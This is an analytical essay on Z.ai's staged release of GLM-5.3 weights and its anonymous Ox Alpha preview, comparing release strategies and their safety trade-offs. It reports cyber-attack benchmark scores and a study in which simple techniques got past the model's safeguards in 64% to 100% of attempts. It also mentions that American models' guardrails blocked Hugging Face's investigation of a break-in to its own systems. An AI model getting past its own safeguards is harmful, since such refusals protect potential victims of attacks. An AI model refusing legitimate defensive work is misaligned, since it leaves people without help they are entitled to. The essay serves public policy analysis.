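Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. The model was better at attacking software than the company had planned. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, was 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was still well ahead on that test at 78.0%, but that GLM-5.3 narrowly beat it on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. All of these scores came from Z.ai.

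The launch post, quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), calls this "a staged approach to release". Selected security partners would evaluate the model first, while Z.ai tested it further and strengthened its safeguards, including systems to screen risky requests and training to refuse malicious ones. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing open weights for safety reasons before.

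Reports differ on who could use GLM-5.3 during those two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described access as limited to selected partners. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, listed subscription and API prices before the weights were released, and Xi was already comparing GLM-5.3's token counts with Ox Alpha's by August 23. Z.ai seems to have opened ordinary hosted access early but withheld the weights, and perhaps the most sensitive cyber functions, which it had said only verified users would get.

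Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights on August 28, exactly two weeks after the announcement. It had said only that they would come in about two weeks. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says at one point that the promised date had passed, but later says that the company delivered as announced. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it had used the time for a comprehensive safety evaluation.

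The license's one unusual condition requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the model to others as a service. This affects a few large cloud companies but does nothing to stop criminals from misusing a copy of the model.

Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved, but later tests give some indication. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous. But even if the model had refused every harmful request at release, those refusals would not have lasted in a downloaded copy.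 Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

The capability findings have wider support. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that in October the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30. The headline of 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) puts the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, which agrees with Z.ai's figures.

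The two weeks therefore probably did little to make the published weights safer, but they gave defenders a public warning and a short head start on repairing software. Anthropic's partners, by contrast, had about two months before Fable 5 opened, and during that time the public had neither the weights nor unrestricted access.

### Two Z.ai models in the same two weeks

From August 20 to 26, Z.ai let anyone use Ox Alpha for free without saying whose model it was. Throughout that preview, Z.ai was withholding the weights of a related model, GLM-5.3, for safety tests.

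| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First appeared | August 14, under its own name | August 20, as Ox Alpha |
| Weights | 753 billion, 40 billion active | 320 billion, 18 billion active |
| First outside users | Selected security partners, and apparently paying customers soon after | Anyone on OpenRouter or OpenCode |
| Safety information at that point | Cyber scores, a description of the safeguards and a reason for the delay | None on the listing |
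| Weights published | August 28 | August 26, with the reveal |
| License | Z.ai's own | MIT |

The simplest explanation is that Z.ai thought the smaller model was less dangerous, and it may have been right. Flash has less than half as many weights as GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, whereas it promoted Flash for its low cost and its ability to handle images and video.

Size is a poor guide to this kind of risk, however. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but further training alone more than doubled its score for writing attacks. Someone who knew only that a model was small, or that its predecessor had been harmless, would have missed the change. Ox Alpha's users knew neither its size nor its predecessor.

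The debate about Ox Alpha was over who had made it, whereas critics of GLM-5.3 could respond to Z.ai's figures for both versions before the weights came out. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would speed up cyberattacks, and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page. Brockman also had a commercial interest, but the public could weigh his warning against Z.ai's claims before the weights were released.

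After August 28, anyone with the hardware could examine both models, but the two differed in what people could check before Z.ai released the weights, which it could not undo. The public learned that Flash was Z.ai's model on the same day the weights came out, which left no time to object beforehand.

### All the kinds of release compared

| Kind of release | Who gets access | Who knows the maker | Tests before access | What the maker publishes | Can the maker withdraw access? | Who learns from the use |
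|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous preview | Anyone who visits the host | The maker and usually the host | Unknown to users | A short listing, through the host | Yes, at any time | The maker and host; users learn a little from their own tests |
| Weights posted without an announcement | Anyone who can download them | Usually everyone, from the account | Unknown until the maker explains | The files, and an explanation later | No | People who study the files; the maker can't see most use |
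| Leaked weights | Anyone who finds a copy | Uncertain until the maker confirms | Perhaps some, but for a different kind of release | Often nothing | No | Whoever has a copy, including attackers |
| Silent change | Existing users | Everyone | The maker's routine checks | Nothing, or a notice afterwards | Yes, by restoring the old version | Mainly the maker |
| Staged hosted release, such as Mythos and Fable | Chosen partners, then the public with safeguards | Everyone | The maker's tests and some outside ones | An announcement and a system card | Yes | The maker and partners, and the public if they report back |
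| Staged release of weights, such as GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 | Chosen partners first, then everyone | Everyone | The maker's tests, then partners' tests between stages | Reasons and some results before the last stage | Only until the weights are out | The maker and partners, then anyone |

An anonymous preview resembles a staged hosted release in one important way, since the maker can end either. In most other ways, it is closer to an unexplained upload. Anyone can use the model, and outsiders don't know what tests the maker ran before releasing it.

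The "Yes" for previews also needs a qualification, because the maker can withdraw the model but can't undo its effects. The user keeps any working attack or faulty script the model has written, and the provider may keep the user's prompts. The same is true of Fable 5, but its customers know whom to contact.

Leaks also limit how much a stage is worth, since Anthropic's restriction on Mythos works only while nobody steals the weights.

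### The case for treating a preview as a stage

A week-long anonymous preview on a gateway is a reasonable way for a lab to learn about a model before committing to it. The lab chooses when the preview ends and can stop it early if something goes wrong. In this respect, an anonymous preview is more cautious than the most famous staged release, GPT-2, because OpenAI could not withdraw even the smallest version once it had released the weights.

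A preview also reaches people whom a lab would not pick as partners. Glasswing's partners are large, skilled organizations that use the model for one purpose. The lab can learn a lot from them about finding software flaws, but very little about how the model behaves when a student asks for help with a failing program or a small company connects the model to its email. Many people like these used Ox Alpha. A few dozen partners may also never see a fault that appears once in a million requests.

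Another argument for open access is fairness. A lab that picks its first users decides who gets a head start, and it tends to pick big companies. Z.ai made this complaint about Mythos, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams needed such tools too. Hugging Face gave an example in July, when it said it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in to its systems after American models' guardrails blocked its requests. A public preview lets a small team try the model on the same day as Microsoft.

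Most previewed models are not the first of their kind. If similar models are already on sale, another week of access to one more adds little danger, and a long process with chosen partners would delay the release without protecting anybody.

### The case against

A staged release is meant to let a lab halt the rollout. The lab should start with people it has reason to trust, so that if the model is more dangerous than expected, the lab learns this from them and not from a victim. An anonymous preview gives up this protection on the first day, because careful testers and determined attackers get the model at the same time, for free, and with less identification than a paying customer would have to provide.

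There is no sign that previews can lead a lab to stop a release for safety reasons. OpenAI could point to Cornell's credibility scores and explain how they affected its decision on GPT-2. Z.ai reported Ox Alpha's traffic and how well its chips handled the load, but did not say what result would have made it withhold the weights. A trial that measures popularity and server load can succeed without showing whether the model is safe to publish.

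Hiding the maker's name adds to the problem because it removes evidence about risk. When people know who made a model, they can look up whether the lab tested earlier models, how it handled past faults and whether it answers reports. They can also tell which other products a warning might concern. If someone had discovered on August 22 that Ox Alpha would help with a serious attack, they could have written to OpenRouter, but they could not have warned users of Z.ai's other models that those models might have the same fault.

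OpenAI named GPT-2's partners and published results, though the partners did much of their work in private. Ox Alpha's users got neither names nor results. The usual defense of a secret release is that the lab has tested the model privately, which may well be true but doesn't give users this information.

### When a preview is good enough

The strength of both arguments depends on what the model can do. For an image editor, or a coding model weaker than several already on sale, the case for previews is stronger, because the lab gets realistic feedback and the worst likely outcome is a bad answer or a leaked prompt.

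The case against anonymous previews is much stronger for a model that might be the first to do something dangerous, because the lab would discover the danger at the same time as everyone else. Neither Anthropic nor Z.ai chose an anonymous preview for its strongest cyber model. Z.ai's choice is more telling because it was running an anonymous preview that same week and knew how to do it.

Users can't tell which kind of model they have. The lab judges privately, before uploading a model, whether it is weaker than what is already on sale, and that judgment can be wrong. Z.ai, for example, did not expect GLM-5.3 to become as good at writing attacks as it did. Early fears can also be exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint test in which American and British government institutes gave 41 tasks to Kimi K3, another powerful open model. It did not achieve the most severe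 kind of attack on any of them, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20.

A lab could remove much of the uncertainty while keeping its code name. It could have an outside tester examine the checkpoint first, and let the host publish the tester's name, the date and the main results with the listing. The host could forward safety reports to the maker and confirm that somebody had read them. If the lab planned to publish the weights, it could reveal its name a couple of weeks before doing so, giving people time to connect their findings with the maker while it could still change its mind. Z.ai left two weeks between revealing its name and publishing the weights for GLM-5.3, but no gap for Flash.
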